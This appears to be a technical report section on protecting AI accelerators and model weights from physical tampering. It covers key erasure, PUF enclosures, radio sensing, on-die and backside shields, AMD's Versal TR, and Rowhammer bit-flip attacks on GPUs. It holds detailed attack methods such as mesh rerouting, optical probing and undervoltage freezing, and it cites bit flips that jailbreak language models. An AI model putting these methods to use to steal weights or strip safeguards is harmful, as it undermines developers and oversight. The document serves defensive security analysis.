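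Designers could instead have the memory do more of the erasing. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) tests a method that writes one row of cells and then copies it inside the chip to up to 32 rows at once, which avoids sending all the replacement data over the memory bus. *CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that deletes its contents whenever it powers up. An attacker has to restore power to read a stolen chip, and that power would also run the erasure. However, memory makers would have to add the function to their chips, and it would not help against an attacker who never lets the power drop.

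### Destroying the key instead

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, one six-billionth of the data in the example. If the accelerator encrypts everything it writes to HBM, destroying the key makes the data unreadable, however long the cells keep their charge. The 4758 uses this method, called cryptographic erasure, for its flash memory.

HBM holds weights only while the machine is running, so the accelerator doesn't need battery-backed memory for the key. It can create a random key each time it starts and keep it only on the die. When a sensor trips, a circuit can clear the key register within a few clock cycles. The circuit should overwrite the key as well as cut power to the register, because Skorobogatov found SRAM that kept data for seconds at room temperature after losing power.

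The circuit also has to erase every copy of the key. Hardware that encrypts terabytes a second would probably contain many encryption engines, each with its own copy of the key or of values calculated from it. Halderman and colleagues' repair method shows that these calculated values can be as useful to an attacker as the key itself.

### Whether current accelerators encrypt their HBM

None of this works if the HBM holds unencrypted weights, and on NVIDIA's H100 it does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the chip's confidential-computing mode, which is meant to prevent a server's operator from reading a customer's data. The customer's software encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it on arrival and stores it unencrypted in a protected region that can cover about 90% of the memory. Access controls block outside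 requests to that region, but they don't protect the contents of a memory stack that someone has removed.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the package and probing the connection to the HBM, on the grounds that such attacks are highly impractical. NVIDIA engineers write in ACM Queue that the protected region lets the GPU process data in HBM at full speed.

The evidence on Blackwell is less direct. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation. They also write that a reset destroys the keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but Nertney's earlier paper on the H100 has almost the same sentence, so it is weak evidence that Blackwell encrypts HBM.

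At least one NVIDIA GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts the data it exchanges with its video memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. That memory sits outside the GPU package, where an attacker can reach the connecting wires more easily.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Rubin protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or access control. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Rubin systems encrypt data travelling between GPUs and CPUs, but this doesn't establish whether data inside the package is encrypted.

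Gu and colleagues studied only NVIDIA, so their findings don't show whether AMD's Instinct accelerators encrypt HBM. AMD's *Developing Tamper-Resistant Designs with UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs* (2025) gives anti-tamper guidance for programmable chips rather than AI accelerators. A buyer who wants to rely on key destruction would need AMD to confirm that the accelerator's HBM is encrypted. Encrypting the server's ordinary memory modules would not be enough, because the weights have to leave those modules to reach the accelerator.

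### What stays exposed on the die

Even when HBM is encrypted, the die has to decrypt each batch of weights because its arithmetic circuits need unencrypted numbers. Its registers and buffers then hold the decrypted weights alongside the user's data and intermediate results. The die also holds the encryption key.

At any moment the die holds only a small part of a large model, so an attacker who freezes it at the instant of a tamper response would recover just that fragment. An attacker who can probe the die while it runs is more dangerous, because over time all the weights in use pass through the same circuits. Destroying the key would stop the accelerator from decrypting more weights, but a sensor has to detect the probe first.

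The tamper response should also clear the buffers. Nertney describes H100 firmware that scrubs registers and on-chip SRAM after a reset, before the GPU is handed to a new user. This protects one customer's data from the next customer, but it depends on the chip restarting normally, and an attacker who has just cut into the package may not let it restart.

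## Enclosures whose own electrical properties form the key

The IBM 4758 cannot protect its keys without a battery. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) report in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that such batteries add weight, rule out long storage and narrow the operating temperature range, which for IBM's later 4765 is only 10 to 35 °C. Makers typically ship battery-backed modules by priority freight, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

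The group's alternative is a cover whose electrical properties supply the key. These properties vary slightly and randomly from one copy to the next. Each time the device starts, it measures the cover and calculates the key from the result. When the power is off, no memory contains the key, so there is no stored key to erase. Drilling through the cover changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. Such a cover is a physically unclonable function (PUF), an object that yields a key from its own manufacturing variations.

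Most PUFs are small circuits inside a chip. They keep a key out of permanent memory, but they can't detect an opened case or a needle probing a nearby data bus. A PUF that encloses the whole circuit board can detect both.

### How the cover produces a key

The cover is a flexible circuit board 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It contains 16 sending conductors and, in a separate layer, 16 receiving conductors, with a grounded copper shield on either side. Wherever a sending conductor passes over a receiving conductor, they form a tiny capacitor. Each of the 256 pairs overlaps about 1,800 times, giving it a total capacitance of roughly 50 picofarads (trillionths of a farad). Etching leaves the copper slightly uneven, so the total varies unpredictably from pair to pair.

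The random part is less than 0.3% of the total. To isolate it, the measuring circuit sends mirror-image signals through two neighbouring sending conductors. The signals almost cancel on the receiving conductor, leaving a small current proportional to the difference between the two capacitances. Eight pairs of sending conductors and 16 receiving conductors give 128 such differences.

An earlier prototype, B-TREPID (2018), used the same principle in an envelope that wraps around the device. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) lists the envelope's size as 18.5 by 9 cm and reports measurements of 50 envelopes and 115 of the newer covers. The two designs responded to outside influences in the same way. The envelope needed a customised manufacturing process, whereas ordinary circuit-board factories can make the cover.

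Enrolment happens once, at the factory. The circuit measures the 128 differences and sorts each into one of 40 bins of equal width. It stores each value's distance from the centre of its bin, along with data for correcting errors later. It then calculates the key from the bin numbers, encrypts the device's secrets with it and discards the key.

Each time the device starts after that, the circuit first checks for cut or shorted conductors. It then measures the differences again, subtracts the stored distances, sorts the results into bins and corrects any errors. If the cover is intact, this produces the original key, and the device can decrypt its firmware and other secrets.

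Once the device is running, the circuit keeps checking for cuts and shorts and measuring the capacitances. It compares each capacitance difference with its value at start-up to catch slow changes, and with the previous reading to catch sudden ones. It also measures the full capacitance of each pair, which should stay within about 15% of the average for the whole cover. If a check fails, the circuit erases the secrets in working memory. It also stops two "heartbeat" signals, which makes the protected computer erase its own secrets.

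### Correcting noise but not damage

Repeated measurements differ, and a key with even one wrong digit cannot decrypt the data. When Immler and colleagues made the bins just wide enough to absorb the circuit's noise, up to 0.1% of values still fell in the wrong bin at room temperature. With 128 values, the key would be wrong in up to 12% of startups (1 − 0.999^128).

Suppose one bin runs from 1,000 to 1,500 in the circuit's units, and a value measures 1,400 at enrolment. That is 150 above the centre of the bin, so the device stores 150. At a later start, noise raises the reading to 1,440. Subtracting 150 gives 1,290, which is in the same bin. If someone drills a hole that raises the reading from 1,400 to 2,000, subtracting 150 gives 1,850, which is in the next bin, so this part of the key is wrong.

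The prototype's bins are about 500 units wide to allow for noise and temperature drift. After the circuit averages ten readings, the noise has a standard deviation of 39 units, so 99.9% of readings fall within 128 units of the true value. Temperature changes between −20 and 60 °C add a drift of up to 130 units. These two margins add up to almost exactly half a bin in each direction.

A few values still come out wrong, usually no more than three to five when the temperature changes. A hole 0.3 mm across alters far more, because it always cuts at least one sending and one receiving conductor. The sending conductor affects 16 differences and the receiving conductor 8, with one in common, so at least 23 values change by 500 units or more. An error-correcting code that repairs ten wrong values could therefore correct the errors in a cold device but not those in a drilled one. The group left the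 choice of code to later work, and its experiments suggest that ten corrections would be too many.

### Drilling and repairing the cover

The team drilled several covers with a rotary tool. To study the effect on the key, they first had to switch off the check for cut conductors, which would have detected every unrepaired hole that cut one. The table shows four of the attacks.

| Hole | Repair | Values moved, out of 128 |
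|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of a sending conductor | None | 127 |
| 0.3 mm, at the middle of a sending conductor | None | 47 |
| 5 mm | Four conductors rejoined with copper wire | 18 |
| 0.3 mm | Cut conductors rejoined | 8 |

The 5 mm hole was big enough for a sensor held over the chip to pick up its electromagnetic signals. The team made this attack easier than it would be in practice by opening the chip's package in advance, leaving out the heatsink and repairing the cover's inner layer before mounting it.

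Each value contributes at least 3.46 bits to the key, or about 443 bits for the whole cover. An attacker who could read every undamaged value would still have to guess the rest. With 23 values missing, the attacker would have to guess about 80 bits, which would take 10,000 computers, each testing a billion keys a second, almost 4,000 years. With 18 missing, the same computers would need about five days to guess 62 bits. With eight missing, one of them could guess the 28 bits in under a second. The error-correcting code would shorten the search further, especially if the attacker worked at the temperature of enrolment, where the code has few natural errors to correct.

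Both repaired holes still changed the full capacitances enough to set off the alarm. Against an attacker skilled at repairs, the cover therefore depends more on the alarm check, which runs inside the measuring chip, than on the loss of the key. An attacker who could disable that check without doing further damage might recover the key.

The team could not test a "Frankenstein" attack, in which someone patches a hole with a piece of another cover, because their laser couldn't cut the material. They also made no estimate for chemical solvents. X-ray images showed the conductors clearly but nothing useful about the random variations.

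The temperature tests used one circuit board and three covers, without the resin that would surround them in a product. After repeated exposure to heat and humidity, most values returned to within 30 units of their original level, and the exceptions were in the cover's unsecured flaps, where the material could flex. CCC's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), a talk by a doctoral researcher in the field for a German hackers' association, still listed ageing and sensitivity to the environment among the drawbacks of such enclosures.

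The designers aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the 4758's. Researchers have continued to work on the theory, as in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025). The drilling results come from the people who built the cover, whereas the 4758 faced independent attackers.

### Attacks on a running device

Recovering the key again takes too long to detect some attacks in time. Measuring the whole cover ten times takes 384 milliseconds, before any error correction or decryption, while a drill advancing at 1 mm a second would get through the cover in about 243 milliseconds.

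The checks on a running device avoid this delay because they don't recalculate the key. A single scan of all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds, and the test for cut conductors is faster. If an attacker cuts the power at the moment of the attack, the device needs enough stored energy to finish erasing its memory, which Immler and colleagues treat as a problem for the rest of the design to solve.

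A running device must also store the recovered key, and the secrets it unlocks, on a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that an attacker could read registers and buses with fine probes or a laser, even through the back of the silicon. It suggests arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF. The prototype partly follows this advice. Its cover sits 7.4 mm above the board, with room for a heatsink in between, and the team estimates that a useful drill would have to be at least 0.5 mm wide. The measuring chip also decrypts data on request without releasing the key, so an attacker who takes over the main computer's software can't copy it. However, the chip is an ordinary microcontroller, and the team says it needs its own defences against probing.

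The cover's key keeps the firmware secret, so an attacker who obtained an unencrypted copy from the manufacturer would not need the key. They could tear off the cover, load the copy and use the hardware. This would matter most if the chip was supposed to obey a licence.

One reply is to make the device's identity depend on the cover. Immler and colleagues combine the cover's key with secrets stored in the chip to form an identifier, so a device without its cover could no longer prove to others that it was genuine. That matters only if the attacker needs their cooperation. The group also mentions blowing fuses to disable the hardware when the device detects an attack, but a device without a battery can't do this while it is switched off.

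### Sensing a whole server by radio

A cover has to fit a particular board, but in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tried to protect an entire server with two antennas. One antenna transmits inside the metal case, and the other receives the signal after it bounces off the walls and components. Inserting a needle or opening the lid changes the reflections. The system compares each reading with a reference recorded when the server was trusted and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

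The method is cheaper than a mesh and can be added to existing machines. The owner can open the case for maintenance and then record a new reference. But the method does not produce a key, so it still needs a battery, and the device has to treat any loss of power as tampering.

The researchers drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot lower metal needles through them. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm once they were 16 mm inside. The second case was a working Dell server with fans. The team first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. For ten days, the robot then inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm while the processors alternated between idle and full load.

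With a laboratory instrument measuring the signal, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. Radio chips that cost less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. The server had 170 usable holes, but the team tested only the 117 in the sensitive region, so these rates exclude most of the places where the antennas gave poor coverage. The team expects more antennas to help. The underside of the main board was probably also exposed, because radio sensing works poorly close to the walls.

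There were no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to exclude them in the same data. Ten days with one server can't show whether false alarms would be rare enough for a large cluster.

A reading took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips. The prototype averaged ten readings, so a quick attack could be over before the average changed much. The team did not try to tap a real circuit or drill into a running machine. They also suggest an untested attack in which a plastic needle, which would barely disturb the radio waves, carries a very thin wire.

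*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses three further problems. The original system transmits across 7 GHz of spectrum, which regulators may not allow. Fans disturb the signal. An attacker with an exact replica of the machine could work out how a needle changes the signal, then transmit an opposite signal to hide the change.

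Their solution is a panel inside the case with 64 small reflectors, which software can switch between two states to change how the radio waves bounce. They tested it in a desktop computer with a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions. Across the full 7 GHz, the system missed none of the needles. When they narrowed the signal to 20 MHz, about the width of a Wi-Fi channel, it missed 77% at one of the better frequencies. The table shows the results for a 20 MHz band with the fan running, first with random panel settings and then with a setting chosen to suppress the fan's effect.

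| Panel setting | Alarm threshold set with | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

The optimised panel largely removes the effect of the fan, but the system still misses about one needle in five. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% per reading would also be far too high for a device that erases itself.

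To defeat the replica attack, the system keeps the panel's setting secret, so the attacker doesn't know which signal would hide the needle. The researchers simulated this attack from their measurements instead of transmitting a real cancelling signal. At the frequencies where the panel had the most effect, an attacker who used an average cancelling signal hid fewer than 10% of the needles. This defence relies on random settings, while the fan results used one carefully chosen setting. The team proposes combining the two approaches by preparing many optimised settings and switching between them at random, but has not tested this.

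## Shields on the silicon, from smart cards to AMD's Versal TR

The cover that Immler and colleagues built needs several millimetres of space above the circuit board, but a smart card is less than one millimetre thick. Makers of smart-card chips therefore build the security mesh into the top wiring layer of the die. The mesh made it much harder to probe a chip from the front, so attackers began attacking from the back. In November 2026 AMD announced a line of programmable AI chips with a second die to protect the back.

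### How an on-die mesh works

A chip has several layers of metal wiring above its transistors, separated by glass. In a chip with a mesh, the top layer contains long, thin lines that zigzag over the circuits, packed so closely that a needle can't pass between them. The lines carry only a test signal. In the simplest design, one end of each line connects to a fixed voltage, and a detector at the other end checks for that voltage. An attacker can defeat the detector by connecting it to any other point at the same voltage.

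A better design sends an unpredictable sequence of bits down each line and compares what arrives with what it sent. Cutting a line stops its bits from arriving, and connecting two lines corrupts the bits on both. The chip responds to either mismatch by resetting itself or erasing its keys.

To reach a data line under the mesh, an attacker has to make a hole without interrupting the test signals. Suppose the mesh lines are 1 micrometre apart and the hole has to be 5 micrometres wide, which cuts about five lines. The attacker can use a focused ion beam to deposit metal strips that carry each cut line's signal around the hole. The bits then take a slightly longer path but still pass the comparison, even with a needle on the data line.

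The attacker can do this work while the chip is off, and loses one card if a repair fails. A smart card draws its power from the reader, so its mesh works only while the card is in use, whereas the IBM 4758's battery keeps its mesh powered at all times.

Designers can respond with narrower lines, a second layer of mesh, or a circuit that measures each line's resistance, which rerouting would change. They can also scramble the order in which the lines connect, so the attacker has to trace them before rerouting them. These measures mainly increase the time and skill the attack requires.

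### Through the mesh, then around it

At the Black Hat security conference in 2010, the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky described an attack on an Infineon security chip protected by a mesh. PC makers used chips of this type as Trusted Platform Modules, components that store a computer's keys. He dissolved the package with chemicals, used a focused ion beam to get past the mesh without setting it off, and placed needles on the bus that carried the chip's unencrypted instructions and data. Developing the attack took him about six months, but someone who already knew the layout could open another chip of the same model much faster. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible and that few people had the skill to carry them out.

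Three years later Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues, including Tarnovsky, avoided the mesh by attacking the chip from the back. They thinned the silicon, then used a focused ion beam to dig towards the transistors, which let them tap signals and alter the circuits. The mesh on the front stayed intact, so it had no damage to detect.

Both attacks relied on equipment that chip makers use to find faults in their own products. In *Understanding Anti-Tamper Technology*, a blog post for the security-chip company Rambus, Best (2020) argues that this equipment will remain available because nobody can bring an advanced chip to market without it. Best expects the most sophisticated attacks to come mainly from national laboratories and other state-funded groups, but Helfmeier's team worked largely at a university, which suggests that the range of capable attackers is wider.

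### Why the back is exposed

In older packages, the die sat face up, with thin wires running from its edges. High-performance chips need thousands of connections, so manufacturers cover the whole face of the die with solder bumps and mount it face down. This flip-chip mounting turns any mesh towards the package and leaves the back of the die unprotected.

Infrared light can pass through the die because silicon readily absorbs only photons with at least about 1.12 electronvolts of energy, enough to free an electron. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon absorbs little light with wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres (1,240 ÷ 1.12).

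An attacker can disturb the chip with a wavelength just below this limit, such as 1,064 nanometres. Enough of the light gets through the silicon to reach the transistors, where some of it releases charge. An attacker who only wants to observe the chip can use about 1,300 nanometres, which releases almost no charge. The voltage on a transistor slightly changes how much of this light it reflects. The attacker focuses a laser on the transistor, makes the chip repeat the same operation many times and averages the reflections until the signal stands out from the noise.

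The wavelength also limits how much detail the attacker can see. The smallest spot is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects. A lens pressed against the silicon can have an aperture approaching 3, which gives a spot of about 220 nanometres at a wavelength of 1,300 nanometres. A spot that size covers more transistors on a current accelerator than on an older chip, so their signals are harder to separate.

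### Reading AMD's 7-series chips through the back

Researchers demonstrated optical probing in 2026 on AMD's 7-series chips, an older family of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). The customer sets an FPGA's circuit design by loading a file called a bitstream, and can encrypt this file to keep the design secret.

*Leakback CRC* describes an attack that exploits a circuit that regularly rereads the configuration memory to check for errors while the FPGA is running. The rereading provides the repetition an attacker needs to probe the chip with a laser. The researchers observed the decrypted data as the circuit read it and reconstructed the complete netlist, the list of a design's components and connections. They couldn't recover data that changed while the chip was running, because the error check doesn't cover it. A thief could use this attack to copy an AI processor's design, but not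 weights loaded into its working memory.

Antonio Saavedra found a second route, which AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) describes. Some customers design their own decryption circuit inside the FPGA and use it to load part of a new configuration while the chip is running. The decrypted data has to pass through an internal port, where Saavedra could read it optically. He tested one model, and AMD believes others in the family have the same weakness.

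An accelerator's die also holds decrypted weights. The 7-series results show that encryption outside the die doesn't protect against someone who can observe the die itself. They may not extend to reading an accelerator's weights, because an accelerator is denser and handles far more data at once.

AMD declined to treat either attack as a flaw it had to fix. Its February bulletin on the first attack, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), places backside attacks outside the 7-series threat model. In its September bulletin on Saavedra's attack, AMD takes the same position and advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or to cover the board with a coating or potting.

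A third attack on the 7-series can prevent a chip from erasing its secrets in time. AMD explains in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that an attacker can drop the supply voltage very quickly to a level at which transistors no longer switch but memories and registers keep their contents. The circuits that should detect the drop and clear the keys are also made of transistors, so they stop before they can act. The attacker then has unlimited time to extract the data. AMD notes that applications following good practice keep keys in registers and memories only briefly, which limits what an attacker can extract.

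### CEA-Leti's backside shield

The French research institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back of secure chips in 2017. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips to protect from*, the shield was a winding metal track between layers of polymer, and disturbing it would typically trigger data erasure. It resembles an on-die mesh moved to the other side of the chip. An attacker has to get through the track before thinning the silicon.

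Cost has kept such shields rare. According to TechRadar, researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that detection-based backside defences are highly effective but expensive and highly customised. AMD now wants to sell this kind of protection as a standard product.

### What AMD has announced

Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant") is a version of AMD's Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 chips, which combine ordinary processor cores, circuits for AI calculations and FPGA-style programmable logic. AMD is aiming the TR version at defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that many organisations currently protect such hardware with their own combinations of enclosures, specialised chips and circuit-board measures.

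The chips are much smaller than data-centre accelerators. AMD (2024) lists 36 billion transistors and up to 170 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the standard version of the largest chip. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU has about 8 TB/s of bandwidth. The AMD chip has 290 megabits (about 36 MB) of memory on the die. The weights of an AI model larger than that would have to be stored in ordinary memory chips on the board, where the shield can't protect them.

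AMD's announcement, reprinted by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, describes a protection die with sensors that covers the whole back of the compute die. AMD bonds the two with what it calls "3D active-on-active technology", meaning both dies contain working circuits. If someone tampers with the protection die or removes it, the chip will not boot.

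AMD's product page also mentions "cryptographic binding" without explaining it. TechRadar infers that each protection die works only with its own compute die, so an attacker couldn't swap in another. IlSoftware.it's *Chip AMD più sicuri* notes that AMD hasn't publicly described how the chip verifies the pairing. The table separates AMD's statements from such interpretations.

| Feature | What AMD states | What the press infers |
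|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sensors across the whole backside | Nothing further |
| Attacks detected | Only specified physical attacks, which AMD has not listed publicly | Optical probing and laser faults |
| Link between the dies | "Cryptographic binding" | The compute die rejects a substitute shield |
| Response | The chip refuses to boot | Nothing further |
| Erasure of memory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

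The manufacturer could create such a binding by giving both dies a shared secret at the factory. At each startup, the compute die would send a random number, and the protection die would return a value calculated from that number and the secret. A substitute die without the secret couldn't return the correct value. This check alone would not stop an attacker who separated the dies and reconnected them with wires, because the genuine protection die would still return the correct value. The sensors would also have to detect the separation.

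AMD has had trouble with connections between dies before. Some of its older FPGAs have several dies side by side in one package, and the designers treated the links between them as internal. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes the package apart can reach these links and read the chip's unencrypted configuration. AMD believes its mitigation solves the problem.

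### Refusing to boot without erasing

If an attacker removes the shield from a switched-off Versal TR, the chip should refuse to boot, which would prevent the attacker from making it decrypt its files. However, any permanent keys stored on the die remain there, and a well-equipped attacker could try to read them directly from the silicon without starting the chip. The IBM 4758 avoids this danger by erasing its keys when someone damages the mesh.

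It is also unclear what happens if someone attacks the chip while it is running. AMD says the protection die detects physical attacks but mentions no response except blocking the next boot. According to TechRadar, Versal chips already monitor voltage, temperature and debug port activity. AMD might let customers connect the new sensors to an alarm that clears keys, but the announcement doesn't describe this option, so a buyer who needs immediate erasure would have to ask for it.

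Refusing to boot might also help enforce a licence, provided the owner couldn't switch off the protection or bypass the boot check. AMD's *Design Security*, however, defines anti-tamper as protecting customers' intellectual property from cloning and reverse engineering, so it treats the customer as the party to protect rather than a possible attacker.

The Versal TR also has new circuits that speed up two digital-signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and customers can use more than one method to check the software at startup. A "memory element aging sensor" adds protection for keys. AMD doesn't explain how it works, but the name suggests that it tracks the slow changes that can leave an imprint of a key in memory. AMD has also improved its glitch detector and added a second one to catch voltage disturbances that hit two power supplies at once.

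### When anyone can test it

AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Until then, customers can develop their products on standard chips that fit the same place on the circuit board. TechRadar notes that independent testing of the protection die can't begin before the samples arrive. All the evidence for the die therefore comes from AMD. The company's claim that no comparable programmable chip has built-in backside protection also rests on its own analysis.

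In a footnote on the product page, AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. AMD refers readers to product documentation for the threat model and the limits, but TechRadar found no public link to that documentation. AMD still treats physical attacks on its server processors as out of scope.

When samples arrive, the obvious test is to repeat the 7-series attacks. The metal wiring in the protection die should block much of an attacker's view, so testers would first have to thin or remove it and see whether the chip still boots. They would also need to attack a chip that is already running and try the rapid voltage drop that froze the 7-series before it could clear its memory.

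### A second die on a kilowatt accelerator

A data-centre accelerator releases most of its heat through the back of the die, where a shield would have to go. The temperature difference across a layer of material is P × t ÷ (k × A), where P is the heat flowing through the layer, t is its thickness, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area. The table gives this difference for an 800-square-millimetre die that releases 1 kW, using typical conductivities.

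| Added layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W per metre per °C) | Extra temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 100 micrometres | 120 | 1 °C |
| Silicon dioxide | 5 micrometres | 1.4 | 4.5 °C |
| Polymer | 5 micrometres | 0.2 | 31 °C |

The silicon of a thin second die would barely raise the chip's temperature, but the bond between the dies and the glass around the shield's wiring would raise it more. A polymer shield like CEA-Leti's suits a smart card, which produces little heat, but even a thin polymer layer could make an accelerator too hot. The figures also assume that heat flows evenly through the die. In a busy area that produces three times the average heat, the shield could raise the temperature by up to three times as much.

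AMD has dealt with a similar cooling problem in desktop processors. It first stacked extra cache memory on top of the processor die, then in 2024 moved the memory underneath so that the hotter processor die could sit closer to the cooler. Designers can't move a backside shield in the same way, because it has to stay between the attacker and the back of the silicon.

The heat would also affect the sensors. An accelerator's temperature can change quickly when a large job starts or stops, and the alarm thresholds would have to allow for this without missing an attack. A false alarm would do more harm if the chip couldn't recover, and AMD doesn't say whether a Versal TR can ever recover once it has refused to boot.

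A shield over the compute die would leave the HBM stacks beside it uncovered. On NVIDIA's H100 those stacks hold unencrypted weights, so the designer would need to encrypt the memory or extend the shield over it. The shielded die and the stacks would also have to end at the same height, or the cold plate couldn't press evenly on both. Still, unlike a sealed box around the server, a shield inside the package would let technicians replace a leaking cold plate or a failed power supply without opening the protected part.

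## Fault injection on model hardware and the checks that catch it

A shield over the die detects someone cutting or removing it. A voltage glitch reaches the circuits through the power supply and leaves the shield intact, so a chip like the Versal TR also needs glitch detectors. On certain GPUs, an attacker can flip bits in memory with an ordinary program, without touching the hardware.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

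Many models store their weights in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent E, and the remaining ten bits, the mantissa, give a fraction f. For most values of E, the number is

±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 15).

The weight 0.5 equals 1 × 2^−1, so f is 0 and E is 14, or 01110 in binary. If a fault flips the first of those five bits, E becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. The same flip multiplies almost any weight below 1 by 65,536, and most weights in a trained network are well below 1.

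Other bits matter much less. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, and flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by about 0.0005.

A single huge weight can ruin a network because each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. A product containing 32,768 outweighs the thousands of others in its sum, and the error spreads through the next layer. The damage depends on the number format. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 in FP16, but into about 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. In an 8-bit integer format, a flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, about half its range.

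The effect also depends on where the fault occurs. A wrong weight in the accelerator's memory affects every request until someone reloads the model, while a fault in the arithmetic circuits usually spoils one calculation and leaves no trace. The security processor, which checks firmware before the rest of the chip starts, doesn't handle weights, but if a fault there lets in an attacker's firmware, that firmware could forge attestation or ignore a licence for as long as the chip runs.

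### Flipping bits in GPU memory with a program

DRAM arranges its cells in rows, and opening one row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. Regular refreshes normally restore the charge before a bit flips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so many times between refreshes that a bit flips in a row the program isn't allowed to change. Researchers have attacked ordinary computer memory this way for more than a decade.

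In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6, a kind of DRAM in separate chips around the GPU. They attacked four of the memory's many banks and found eight bits that flipped. The most vulnerable flipped after a single row was opened about 12,300 times within one refresh period.

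The team then used these bits to attack five image-recognition networks with FP16 weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to occupy the vulnerable memory. The team made 50 attempts for each network and vulnerable bit, shifting the weights each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. The table shows the share of images that the networks classified correctly after a single flip in either the top exponent bit or the lowest mantissa bit.

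| Network | No flip | Top exponent bit | Lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The worst of 50 attempts overstates the effect of a single random bit flip, but an attacker can try repeatedly. For this exponent bit, the average accuracy loss exceeded 99% after eight attempts.

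A careful attacker would choose bit flips that change only one kind of behaviour, because a network that always answers wrongly is easy to notice. According to the title of *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), at most 25 targeted flips are enough to jailbreak large language models, or get past their refusal of harmful requests. GPUHammer's eight flips would have given an attacker little choice of targets.

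The attack also requires the attacker's and the victim's data to be in the same memory bank, so a cloud provider can prevent it by giving each customer a whole GPU, as NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode does.

Later attacks don't need a second customer. *GPUBreach* (2026) targets the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. A bit flip in the right entry gives the attacker's program access to its own page table, and from there to all of the GPU's memory, where it could read or rewrite any weights. The program may also be able to take over the whole computer by corrupting data belonging to the GPU's driver, which runs on the host processor with high privileges.

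Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports two more attacks, by teams working independently, that gave full control of the host's memory. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and both attacks required it to be off, as it is in default BIOS settings.

### What error correction misses

The standard defence is an error-correcting code (ECC). On cards like the A6000, the memory controller probably stores one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A flipped bit changes whether the count is odd or even in every group it belongs to, and the combination of changed groups identifies the bit.

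Two flips in the same 16 bytes produce a combination that doesn't match any single bit, so the hardware can report the error but not repair it. Three flips can produce the combination for some other bit. The hardware then flips that bit, which adds a fourth error, and passes the data on as correct.

Lin and colleagues found that error-correcting code (ECC) made machine-learning programs on the A6000 3–10% slower and took up 6.5% of the memory. ECC would have corrected every bit flip in their attack, but it is off by default on workstation cards.

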